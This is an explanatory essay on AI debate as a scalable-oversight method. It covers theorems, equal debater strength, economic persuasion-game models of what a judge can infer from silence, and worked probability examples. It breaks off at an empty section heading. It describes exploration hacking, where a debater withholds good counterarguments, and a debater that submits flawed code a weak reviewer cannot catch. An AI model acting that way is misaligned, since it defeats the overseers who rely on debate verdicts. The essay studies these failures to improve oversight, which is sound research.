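# Judges' uncertainty about debaters' relative knowledge and strength in AI debate

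## What a debate guarantee says, and where the debaters' strength enters it

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge on their own. Work on it has so far been mostly theoretical and experimental. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict determines which of them earns the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method to address the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors, which researchers now call scalable oversight.

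Much of the case for debate rests on theorems that give conditions under which the side with the right answer wins. Many of those conditions concern how much the debaters can compute, what they know, and how well they play. The judge is badly placed to check these conditions, because someone who cannot tell whether an answer is right will usually also struggle to tell whether the two systems arguing about it are equally good.

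### The game and its reward

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater maximises its own chance of winning. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. The hope is that training pushes both towards the truth, because a lie gives the opponent something to expose. Irving and colleagues hypothesised that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but treated whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

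Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the game with a code review. One debater writes a large pull request (a set of changes to a program) and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes what an outside library does when it is called in one of those steps. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version. The judge can now decide the debate by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the pull request.

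This shortcut depends on the reviewer's skill. A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible objections and replies, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only if strong debaters chose it. If the reviewer misses the bad library call and quibbles about a variable name instead, it will lose, and the judge will reward broken code.

Developers would use the verdict as a reward to train the debaters, typically in self-play, where a model competes against a copy of itself and learns from wins and losses. Irving and colleagues thought that after training, a debater could just state its answer without a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead proposes continuing the debate without human judges and trusting the first model's output as long as the second does not point out a flaw. In the 2018 design, a weak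 critic does its damage during training, but in the 2023 design it can also do damage on every later question.

### Equilibrium, and which equilibrium

Debate theorems describe a game's equilibria, not any particular pair of trained models. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither debater could do better by changing only its own. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses a variant, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other then picks its best reply. Both have approximate versions, in which a debater might still gain a little by switching.

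In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say a developer would have to defend two separate claims, one that training reaches an equilibrium and the other about what holds once it does. The debaters' strength matters to both. They require honesty to be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing limits, since otherwise training could not be expected to reach the equilibrium. They also worry about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. One of their examples is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it does not want people to know about them. To the judge, such a debater is weak even if it could argue better.

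A game can have several equilibria, and economists who design rules for self-interested players distinguish two standards. Rules partially implement an outcome if at least one equilibrium produces it. For debate, that would mean honesty is one stable way to play, possibly among others. Rules fully implement the outcome if every equilibrium produces it, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds.

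The difference between the partial and full standards is easy to overlook. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) describes the partial standard as "merely ensuring truth-telling is an equilibrium". The revelation principle, a standard tool in mechanism design, lets a designer replace any mechanism with one that asks the players for their information and has an equilibrium in which they answer truthfully. As *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) points out, the principle does not constrain the new mechanism's other equilibria. Debate researchers have mostly aimed for the full standard. Irving and colleagues hoped for honesty in all Nash equilibria (the ordinary kind defined above), and Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2026 count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

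Because the reward is zero-sum, a given player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium, provided both players choose from fixed, finite sets of strategies. So if an honest strategy gets more against the opponent's best reply than any strategy that lies often, no equilibrium contains frequent lying. But that best reply has to be in the opponent's set. In the 2026 paper, those sets might be, for example, all language models of a given architecture and size. If no model in the reviewer's set can find the flaw in the pull request, and the judge sides with an author whose code survives review, then the author loses no reward by submitting flawed code, and the game has an equilibrium in which it does so.

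### Completeness, soundness and the oracle

Human judgement does not come as a formula, so the theorems represent it as an oracle, a source that answers each question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. In the 2023 model, the debaters and the judge (the "verifier" in complexity theory) can all consult the oracle. When the verifier asks, a real person has to answer, so the aim is to keep the verifier's questions few. When a debater asks, it predicts what the person would say, using what it learned in training. This set-up already assumes a form of equality between the debaters, because both receive the oracle's exact answers and so neither can predict human judgement better than the other.

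Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023 define a guarantee by two conditions. Take the claim "this pull request works as intended". Debater $A$ defends it, debater $B$ attacks it, and the verifier outputs $V=1$ if the claim wins. For two numbers with $c > \tfrac12 > s$:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and $A$ follows the honest strategy, then $\Pr[V=1] \ge c$ against every possible opponent.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and $B$ follows the honest strategy, then $\Pr[V=1] \le s$ against every possible opponent.

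Under a debate guarantee, a correct claim wins if someone defends it properly, and a false claim does not win if someone opposes it properly. The debaters' strength matters because they must be strong enough to defend or oppose the claim properly.

Suppose the code is flawed, and the reviewer finds the flaw and demonstrates it to the judge in 80 debates out of 100. Flawed code wins the other 20, so $s = 0.2$. Holding three debates and taking the majority verdict lowers this to about 0.10 if the debates fail independently. If a weaker reviewer succeeds in only 40 debates out of 100, flawed code wins 60 percent of the time, which breaks the soundness condition, and taking the majority of three raises this to about 0.65. Only the reviewer differs between the two cases, not the rules of the debate. A judge who sees few flaws exposed cannot tell from that alone whether the code is clean or the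 reviewer is weak.

In these conditions, the honest debater is $A$ if the claim is true and $B$ if it is false, and the protocol has to supply an honest strategy for each case. Because the judge does not know which case holds, a theorem that formally places a requirement only on "the honest debater" in practice places it on both debaters. The author must be able to defend good code against misleading objections, and the reviewer must be able to expose the flaws in bad code. If only the author can do this, bad code may get through along with the good, and if only the reviewer can, good code may fail.

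Experimenters can get around this by fixing in advance which debater is honest and which one lies, as Irving and colleagues proposed. This is a sensible way to measure whether honesty wins, but it doesn't help a judge who wants to use debate to find out the answer.

### What it means for the debaters to be equal

Irving and colleagues state that the debaters have to be roughly equal in strength, since a debater that is much too strong may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Their remedy was to run both debaters on the same weights, the learned parameters of the model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists equal ability among the assumptions of debate that may not be realistic. However, "strength" and "ability" cover several things in this literature, and these do not always go together.

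Computing power is the kind of strength that the theorems usually measure, as running time or circuit size. It is the number of steps a debater can take before it has to speak. Skill is how well the debater uses those steps, including which objections it thinks of, which one it picks, and how clearly it explains that objection to the judge. Answering correctly is only part of skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does not report how accurately its debaters answer the underlying questions, on the ground that a debater assigned a false statement must also argue persuasively against its own knowledge.

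Information is a third kind of advantage. If the author has seen the production logs and the reviewer has not, extra computing time will not necessarily make up the difference. Experimenters often use information as a substitute for the other two because it is easy to control. Irving and colleagues suggested this for testing debate with a judge who is not really outclassed. The debaters see something that the judge cannot, so "knows more" replaces "thinks better". But evidence about debaters who know more does not automatically carry over to debaters who reason better. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) draws a similar distinction in economics, between an agent's execution capability, the actions it can carry out, and its information capability, the signals it receives about the world.

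Shared weights give both debaters the same underlying model, but they do not ensure that both have the same documents. They also do not remove any advantage from speaking first or last, which Irving and colleagues discussed as a separate problem.

"The debaters are equal" is ambiguous in another way, which matters more for the judge. It can mean that the two AI systems are equal, that the judge knows they are equal, or that the debaters know what the judge believes. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

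In the code review, suppose the author and reviewer are equally good but the judge suspects that the reviewer is weak. The reviewer's silence about a module is then stronger evidence that the module is sound than the judge thinks, so the judge may reject a correct verdict or pay for an unnecessary audit. If the reviewer is weak but the judge thinks it is strong, the judge may approve bad code. An author that knows the judge treats silence as approval, and that this reviewer is very bad at finding timing bugs, can tell that it is likely to get away with cutting corners on timing.

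The complexity-theoretic models leave most of this out. Their verifier is a fixed procedure with no beliefs, and whether its verdict is right depends on what the debaters can do. A person deciding whether to trust the verdict still has to rely on beliefs about what they can do. The framework of Bergemann and colleagues includes beliefs in the model itself. A full description of an agent includes what it believes about the other agents' preferences and capabilities, what it believes about their beliefs, and so on, and the designer knows none of this for certain.

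### Four kinds of assumption

Guarantees for debate, and for its nearest alternatives, differ most in what they assume about the two sides.

The most demanding assumption is perfect play, meaning that each debater always finds its best move, no matter how much computing that takes. Under this assumption, neither debater can be stronger than the other in computing power or skill. The 2018 theorem, which relates debate to a large class of problems called PSPACE, assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system plays optimally and that debaters' behavior near the optimum is what matters.

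A guarantee can instead require a minimum competence from the honest debater. In the 2023 definition, the honest strategy must run within a stated time limit, while the opponent may have unlimited time. This kind of guarantee doesn't compare the debaters, so it holds however unequal they are, as long as the honest one meets the minimum. Since either debater may turn out to be the honest one, the judge needs to know that both meet it. The minimum may be high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key limitation is that the models must be able to produce reasoning, possibly very long, that careful human analysis could have checked.

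Another option is to assume a known bound on the difference between the debaters. The 2026 work on prover-estimator debate measures their complexity "purely relatively", defining one debater's strategies as those that can be built from the other's with a limited amount of extra computation. The aim is to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. With a relative bound, nobody has to know how much computation it would take to find such a flaw, but somebody does have to know how large the gap between the debaters is, or at least make sure that the debater who needs more computing power gets it.

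Finally, Chen and colleagues need no assumption about a rival, because they drop the second debater and have the verifier question a single AI system, the "prover". They instead require either that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, or that the oracle have a particular algebraic structure. The prover's strength still matters, since some of their protocols are sound against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, and others only against one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

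## What a judge can infer from an unanswered claim: economic models since 1986

When the reviewer of a pull request raises no objection to a module, the judge has to decide what that silence means. This question does not arise in the complexity-theoretic models, because their verifier has no beliefs to revise. Economists have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly with courts in mind. In their "persuasion games", parties who want different verdicts choose how much of their evidence to show a judge, who draws conclusions from what they show and what they leave out. The parties can usually hide evidence but cannot forge it. AI debaters may also make things up, which makes the judge's task harder, so the difficulties in these models are likely to be at least as bad in AI debate.

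### When both parties hold all the evidence

The basic argument needs only one party. Suppose a surgeon has a file that rates the care she took from 1 to 5, and she wants the judge to believe the rating is as high as possible. If it is 5, she shows the file. A judge who sees no file can therefore rule out a 5, so a surgeon with a 4 would rather show hers than let the judge assume something worse. The same reasoning then applies to a 3 and to a 2. Only a surgeon with a 1 has no reason to show her file, so the judge can infer her rating from her silence. Economists call this unravelling. The argument works only if the judge can follow the reasoning and knows that the surgeon has the file.

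Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties can make up for a judge who doesn't know the subject or can't reason strategically. They found that it generally cannot, but that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for such knowledge and reasoning. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, explain this by noting that evidence always favours one side or the other, and the side it favours will disclose it. The judge therefore need not wonder what is missing. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2017), surveying this literature in *The First and Last Word in Debates*, describe the judge in Milgrom and Roberts's debates as an automaton.

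This is about the best result one could hope for when using debate with a weak judge, but it depends on strong assumptions about the parties. According to Demougin and Fluet, the argument is straightforward if both litigants are known to have access to all the verifiable evidence and if submitting it costs little compared with what is at stake. Milgrom and Roberts's automaton can be unsophisticated because the parties have complete information. If the side that a document would help does not have it, the automaton rules as though the document did not exist.

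In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) describe a case in which a judge can infer the facts from the parties' silence. Both parties have perfectly accurate evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, of whether the defendant was negligent. Both know what is on the tape, and both expect the judge to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. The judge knows all of this except what the tape shows. If nobody plays it, the judge should conclude that the defendant was negligent, because a defendant cleared by the tape would have played it. This holds whether the law requires the judge to be 1 percent or 99 percent sure.

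Hay and Spier use the example to separate the standard of proof, which is how sure the judge must be, from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody produces the evidence. If the plaintiff bears the burden, she plays the tape exactly when it shows negligence, and the defendant never plays it. If the defendant bears it, he plays the tape exactly when it clears him, and the plaintiff never plays it. The verdict is correct in both cases, so Hay and Spier choose between the two rules on cost alone. The plaintiff should bear the burden if the probability of negligence times her cost of proving it is smaller than the probability of proper care times the defendant's cost of proving it. Other things being equal, the party with cheaper access to the evidence should bear the burden.

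### When silence may mean ignorance

These results assume the judge knows that the silent party had something to say. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) drops that assumption. In its model, an arbitrator sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff, based on what the two submit. The arbitrator can verify the submissions but not how much each party knows. A party who submits nothing may be hiding bad news or may have no news at all, so the unravelling argument has "no force", in Shin's words. A party also cannot prove its ignorance. D'Agostino and Seidmann point out that a litigant can prove that a piece of evidence was available to it only by presenting that evidence.

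Shin found that in some of the game's equilibria, the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule and decide by a single probability distribution over the facts that matter for the award. The distribution's parameters reflect uncertainty about how precise each party's information is, so the right ruling on the same submissions changes when one party becomes better informed. D'Agostino and Seidmann report that Shin interprets the weight given to each side's evidence as a burden of proof.

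A simplified version of Demougin and Fluet's set-up shows which way the weights should shift. Suppose there is one further piece of evidence, equally likely to favour the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff has access to it with probability $v$ and the defendant with probability $u$, and each of them shows it only if it helps. If the evidence favours the plaintiff, the judge sees nothing when the plaintiff lacks it, which has probability $1-v$. If it favours the defendant, the judge sees nothing with probability $1-u$. By Bayes' rule,

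$$\Pr[\text{evidence favours plaintiff} \mid \text{silence}] = \frac{1-v}{(1-v)+(1-u)}.$$

Suppose the defendant is a hospital that has the relevant file with probability 0.9, and the plaintiff is a patient who has it with probability 0.3. If neither produces it, the chance that the file favours the patient is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 percent. Silence counts against the party who was more likely to have the evidence, so that party should bear the burden of proof. If the two are equally likely to have the file, the chance is one half, whether both nearly always have it or both hardly ever do. The judge therefore needs to know only the ratio of the parties' chances of lacking the file, but a judge who mixed up the two parties would put the chance at 12.5 percent.

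Shin (1998) used this kind of inference to defend adversarial procedure in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. He compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone and is assumed to be, on average, as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure still does strictly better, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof and so learn from contests that look inconclusive. Shin's 1996 working paper traces the advantage to increasing marginal returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the lone investigator's information.

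The hospital example, which is much simpler than Shin's model, gives an idea of the size of the effect. An investigator who finds the file with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, has to guess in the other 40 percent of cases and so is wrong in 20 percent overall. A judge who hears both parties and rules for the patient after silence is wrong only when the file favours the hospital and the hospital does not have it, which happens in 5 percent of cases. A judge who mistakenly believes the patient is better informed rules for the hospital after silence and is wrong in 35 percent of cases. A judge who has no idea which party is better informed and flips a coin after silence is wrong in 20 percent, the same as the investigator. In this example, hearing both parties therefore improves on the lone investigator only if the judge knows which one is better informed, and a mistaken belief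 about this raises the error rate by the same 15 percentage points that a correct one lowers it.

Even if the judge knows $u$ and $v$, the correct inference from silence can depend on what the parties expect the judge to infer. Demougin and Fluet describe two equilibria of a lawsuit in which the victim probably has only limited evidence against a physician. The legal standard is the same in both equilibria, and so is how well informed the parties are. In one, the judge presumes negligence if the limited evidence stands alone. The physician therefore has every reason to produce anything that would clear him, so his silence justifies the presumption. In the other, the judge does not find the physician liable on the limited evidence. The physician expects to win anyway, so he has no reason to pay to submit more, and the judge correctly treats his silence as uninformative.

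This case meets the partial standard from mechanism design but not the full one, because an efficient equilibrium exists but the parties need not end up in it. Demougin and Fluet offer two remedies. A higher court or a statute can require judges to put the burden on the physician, or the judge can announce during the proceedings how she will rule if nobody adds anything. In their model, the announcement leaves only the efficient equilibrium. Both remedies change what the parties expect, but neither helps the judge estimate how likely the physician was to have further evidence, and an announcement helps only if it puts the burden on the right party.

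Later models kept the assumption that judges cannot tell ignorance from concealment. In Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013), *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, each expert has a known probability of having observed the truth, and an informed expert may pretend to be uninformed. In Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial Persuasion with Cross-Examination*, the parties can question each other about what they are holding back. This helps the judge recognise a report that leaves things out, but verdicts need not improve. The parties gather less evidence, partly because hiding it is harder and partly because each can rely on cross-examination to counter the other.

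### When one side can afford to argue longer

Parties who know everything may still stay silent if testifying is expensive. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), both parties know the exact damages owed. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating costs extra. Suppose the judge initially expects damages of 100 and the fixed cost is 5. If the true figure is 103, neither side gains enough from testifying, and the judge awards 100. If it is 110, the plaintiff testifies and claims nearly 111, and the judge, who knows what exaggeration costs, infers the true figure of 110. Joint silence leaves the judge's initial estimate unchanged because the two parties face the same costs and behave symmetrically. If testifying cost one of them more, joint silence would change the estimate.

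*The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) analyses the case where the costs differ. Two advocates try to win over a judge, who is a voter in the paper's main example. At the start nobody knows which advocate is right, and each is equally likely to be. As long as one of the advocates pays to keep the contest going, all three see the same noisy signal, which drifts towards the truth. The advocate who is behind pays, since the one who is ahead has no reason to. When the advocate who is behind gives up, the judge picks the other one.

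In the only equilibrium, each advocate gives up once the judge's belief in him has fallen to a fixed level. Let $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, measure how persistent advocate $i$ is, so that he quits when the judge's probability that he is right drops to $(1-\alpha_i)/2$. Then advocate 1 wins with probability $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, and the judge picks the right advocate with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\alpha_1\alpha_2}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}.$$

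If both advocates have a persistence of 0.8, the judge is right 90 percent of the time. If advocate 2's persistence falls to 0.2, this drops to 66 percent, and advocate 1 wins 80 percent of the time although he is right in only half of all contests. When advocate 1 wins, the judge can be only 60 percent sure that he is right, compared with 90 percent when advocate 2 wins. Even if advocate 1 never gave up, the judge would be right only 67 percent of the time, because the contest usually ends when the less persistent advocate drops out.

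An advocate with lower costs persists longer, which discourages his opponent, who then gives up sooner. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that raising the stronger advocate's cost, for example by limiting campaign donations, can make the judge more accurate, but only if the gap between the advocates is wide enough. When the two are close, raising either one's cost makes the judge less accurate, and raising the weaker one's cost always does. Raising advocate 1's cost cannot help unless advocate 2's persistence is below about 0.48, and this threshold is lower if advocate 1 sometimes gives up. Whoever sets the limits therefore needs to know both which advocate is stronger and by how much.

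Setting a burden of proof is a milder intervention. The judge commits in advance to choose advocate 1 only if her final belief in him exceeds some threshold, which need not be one half. A higher threshold means that advocate 1 is behind more of the time and so provides more of the information. Gul and Pesendorfer show that if advocate 1 has the lower cost of providing information and both advocates are equally likely to be right at the outset, the best threshold is above one half. Under that threshold, advocate 2 wins more often than advocate 1, despite being the weaker of the two.

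The judge has to commit to this burden, even though it can require her to rule against the side she considers more likely to be correct. With a threshold of 60 percent, for example, she would have to rule against the stronger advocate if he stopped when she thought him 55 percent likely to be right. She also has to identify the stronger advocate correctly, because moving the threshold slightly from one half against the advocate with the higher cost lowers her accuracy. Unlike in Shin's model, her mistake is in setting the rules, which then lead the advocates to produce less information. She still reads the signal correctly whatever the advocates' costs are, and giving up reveals nothing about the truth, because the advocates know no more than she does.

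Gul and Pesendorfer then consider a case in which one advocate, the defendant, knows whether he is liable, but the plaintiff and the judge do not. In the equilibrium they describe, an innocent defendant never gives up. A guilty one holds out until the judge's belief in his innocence falls to a certain level, then starts to drop out at random, at a rate that exactly offsets any further evidence against him. While the defendant stays in, the judge's belief cannot fall below that level, which Gul and Pesendorfer call a signalling barrier, however much evidence accumulates.

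The judge's belief can end up far from what the signal alone implies. Suppose the barrier is 30 percent and the signal alone would imply only a 5 percent chance of innocence. For the judge to remain at 30 percent, about 88 percent of guilty defendants must already have dropped out, which makes the defendant's persistence evidence of innocence.

In this equilibrium an innocent defendant always wins. A guilty defendant's chance of winning depends on the plaintiff's costs but not on his own, so raising the defendant's costs shortens the trial without making it more accurate. The judge counts the defendant's persistence in his favor because she knows that he is informed and understands what holding out costs him. If he were as uncertain as everyone else and just had money to spend, his persistence would not be evidence of innocence, but a judge who believed he was informed would still count it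 in his favor.

Each of these corrections requires knowing something about who is better informed or who can argue more easily. Bergemann and colleagues' 2026 work on mechanism design is about designers who lack this knowledge.

### What silence is worth when the opponent's skill is uncertain

A small calculation shows how much can go wrong when the judge has to guess. It is an illustration and does not come from the papers above. A claim contains a flaw with probability 0.5. If there is a flaw, the opponent exposes it with detection probability $d$, and the opponent never invents a flaw that is not there. The judge hears no objection. A flawed claim produces silence with probability $1-d$ and a sound claim always does, so

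$$\Pr[\text{flaw} \mid \text{silence}] = \frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

The hospital formula also applies when only one side can ever have decisive evidence. An opponent can produce a flaw, but no single document can prove that a sound claim has none. The comparison between the two sides therefore depends only on how good the opponent is.

Silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to 4.8 percent when $d = 0.95$, but only to 33 percent when $d = 0.5$. A judge who mistakes the weaker opponent for the stronger one will underestimate the risk by a factor of seven. If she accepts claims with at most a 10 percent chance of a flaw, silence is enough only when the opponent catches at least 89 percent of flaws.

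Suppose now that the judge knows she is unsure whether the opponent is strong, with $d = 0.95$, or weak, with $d = 0.1$, and considers the two equally likely. For a single silence, she can use the average, 0.525, and correctly calculate a 32 percent chance of a flaw. She then gives the same opponent five chances to object, each independent of the others given the opponent's skill, and the opponent stays silent every time. If she still uses the average, she calculates that a flawed claim survives five rounds with probability $0.475^5$, or about 0.024, and concludes that the chance of a flaw is 2.4 percent.

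The correct figure is 22.8 percent. A flawed claim survives five rounds against the strong opponent about three times in ten million, and against the weak one 59 percent of the time. Averaged over the two cases, it survives 29.5 percent of the time, and $0.295/1.295$ is 22.8 percent. With more rounds both figures fall, but the one based on the average falls much faster, so it understates the risk by an ever larger factor:

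| Rounds of silence | Chance of a flaw, using the average $d$ | Chance of a flaw, averaging over the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 14.8% |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 5.7% |

The judge's mistake is to average the detection probabilities before working out the effect of five rounds, which amounts to assuming an opponent of middling skill when the opponent is either strong or weak. Skill is a lasting trait, so an opponent that is weak in the first round is weak in all five, and its later silences are almost as uninformative as its first. Averaging first would be right if a new opponent, strong or weak with equal chance, examined the claim in each round, because a strong opponent would then often follow a weak one.

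More generally, the average of $(1-d)^n$ over the possible opponents is at least $(1-\bar d)^n$, where $\bar d$ is the average detection probability and $n$ is the number of rounds. As $n$ grows, almost all the remaining risk comes from the weakest opponent that the judge considers possible. If the weak opponent could not see this kind of flaw at all ($d = 0$), the chance of a flaw would level off at one third as rounds were added.

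The judge does better to test the opponent first. Suppose that before the five rounds she gives it a different claim, which she knows is flawed, and it exposes the flaw. The chance that the opponent is strong rises from 50 to about 90 percent. If it then stays silent for all five rounds, the chance of a flaw in the claim she cares about is 5.3 percent. Without the test, she would need 21 rounds of silence to get that low. The test helps this much only if the opponent is as good at finding flaws in the claim she cares about as it was at finding the flaw in the test claim.

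## Debate between perfect players: the 2018 proposal

If the judge knew that the opponent never misses a flaw, the detection probability would be 1, and the judge could take an unanswered claim as true. Irving and colleagues proved their 2018 theorem for debaters of this kind. The theorem cannot settle their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because nothing is difficult for a perfect debater. It does show how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide if the debaters refuted every lie that has a refutation.

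Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement, so the debate ends when a debater no longer believes it can change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure. A debater loses if it drops its line of argument, for example by switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

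These rules suit debaters who always know the best argument. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, he resigns after Alice's objection, and the traveller goes to Alaska without learning that the objection could be answered.

### The theorem and its proof

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. It reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice, who argues for "yes", wins. The range of questions that the judge can settle grows with the number of statements:

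- With no statements, the judge computes $H(q)$ alone. This covers the class P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- If Alice makes one statement $x$, the answer is yes when $\exists x\, H(q,x)=1$. This covers NP, the problems where a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly.
- If Bob may reply with $y$, the answer is yes when $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)=1$, meaning that some statement by Alice survives every reply. In this way a judge who can only compare two destinations can find the best of any number of them.

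If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the condition becomes

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\exists x_{n-1}:\; H(q,x_0,\dots,x_{n-1})=1.$$

By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has this form for a suitable $H$. The rest of the proof treats the formula as a game in which Alice chooses the values after each $\exists$ and Bob chooses the values after each $\forall$. At the last statement, Alice wins if some choice makes $H$ output 1. One step earlier, Bob wins if he can make a choice that leaves her without such a statement. Working backwards like this shows that every position is a win for one of them, and that the opening position is a win for Alice exactly when the formula is true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace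 the idea of unlimited players persuading a polynomial-time judge back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

The proof relies on the debaters' unlimited computing power to go from "a winning statement exists" to "the debater makes it". If each statement is one bit, there are $2^n$ possible debates, and no known method finds the best move in every such game without exponential work. The judge runs $H$ once, on the debate that took place. Both debaters need unlimited computing power because either may be right. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and describe the unlimited debaters and the error-free judge as simplifications that richer models should revisit.

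### Counting primes against a fallible opponent

One of their examples is a debate about the number of primes below $2^n$. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge gets the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob picks a half whose count is false. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after $n$ choices by Bob they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For $n=200$, the judge needs about 200 subtractions and one test. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for finding the total takes roughly $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$, but the theorem assumes that the debaters know the answer.

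Now take $n=20$ and suppose Bob can make mistakes. There are 82,025 primes below $2^{20}$, but Alice claims 82,026. She gives the correct count for the lower half, 43,390, which leaves 38,636 for the upper half, one too many. If Bob picks the lower half, Alice can answer truthfully until the end. She does best to keep the error in one half, because if both counts were wrong, Bob could not choose wrongly. Bob therefore has to choose correctly 20 times in a row.

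The table shows how his accuracy in each choice affects his detection probability over the whole debate. The last column gives the chance that Alice's total is false when she wins, assuming half of her totals are false and she defends the true ones without error.

| Bob's accuracy per choice | Detection probability | Chance of a false total when Alice wins |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 15% |
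| 95% | 36% | 39% |
| 90% | 12% | 47% |

The judge sees nothing unusual when Bob fails, because the counts add up and the last number is prime or not prime, as Alice said. If Bob gets nine choices out of ten right, Alice's victory is almost no evidence for her claim, even though Bob may seem competent.

Longer debates leave less room for error. To catch the lie at least half the time, Bob needs an error rate per choice below about 3.4 percent in a 20-round debate and 0.35 percent in a 200-round debate. Alice needs similar reliability to defend a true total, because one wrong half-count commits her to a false claim. If each of her splits is right 90 percent of the time, a perfect Bob beats her in 88 percent of 20-round debates even though her total is correct.

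Repeating the debate helps if Alice never errs when defending a true total and Bob's mistakes are independent. The judge can then reject the total the first time Alice loses. If Bob makes each choice correctly with 90 percent probability, 24 debates are enough to catch a false total 95 percent of the time. Li and colleagues use a similar calculation for their own protocol. If Bob picks out a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, he catches the lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the number of repetitions has to grow in proportion to $\rho^d$. In the prime-counting debate, the judge must know Bob's accuracy to choose the right number of repetitions.

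### Self-play and the analogy with Go

Irving and colleagues expected self-play to give both debaters the same weights and to adjust the difficulty of the task to their skill. At first, Alice only has to beat a Bob who argues at random. As each debater improves, the other has to improve too. By 2018, self-play had produced very strong programs for Go, chess and shogi.

But the theorem assumes perfect debaters, and self-play only makes them equal. If Bob picks the right half nine times out of ten, two copies of him are equally matched but still miss most lies. Experiments in 2020 also showed that some arguments contain flaws that neither of two equal debaters can find. Irving and colleagues worried that once self-play has taught both debaters to be honest, they may forget how to refute lies, and one of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier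 versions of the debaters sometimes prevents such cycles, but they note that it is not guaranteed to.

The paper's main analogy is with Go. The best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. Even a novice can count the final score. Irving and colleagues add that an amateur who watches one game between two professionals can infer that the winner is probably the better player.

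A game's outcome depends on both the position and the players, so the amateur has to assume that the position was fair to learn about the players, while a judge has to assume that the players were equal to learn about the position. Suppose the better side of a position wins 75 percent of games between equal players, which is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that the player on the worse side would beat this opponent 90 percent of the time from an even position, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the odds multiply, as in common rating systems, the better side wins only 25 percent of the time. The players also need to be skilled, because a game between two beginners is weak evidence about the best opening move.

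Inferring strength from results can fail too, even in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. The attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet the attacking programs lose to most amateurs. They win by luring KataGo into blunders, such as letting them capture a large ring of its stones. Two copies of KataGo are equal opponents with the same blind spot, which self-play had not removed.

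The attackers could query KataGo's network throughout their training while KataGo stayed fixed. A debater in self-play would lack this advantage, since both sides would keep learning. However, Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

### Variants that reduce asymmetry

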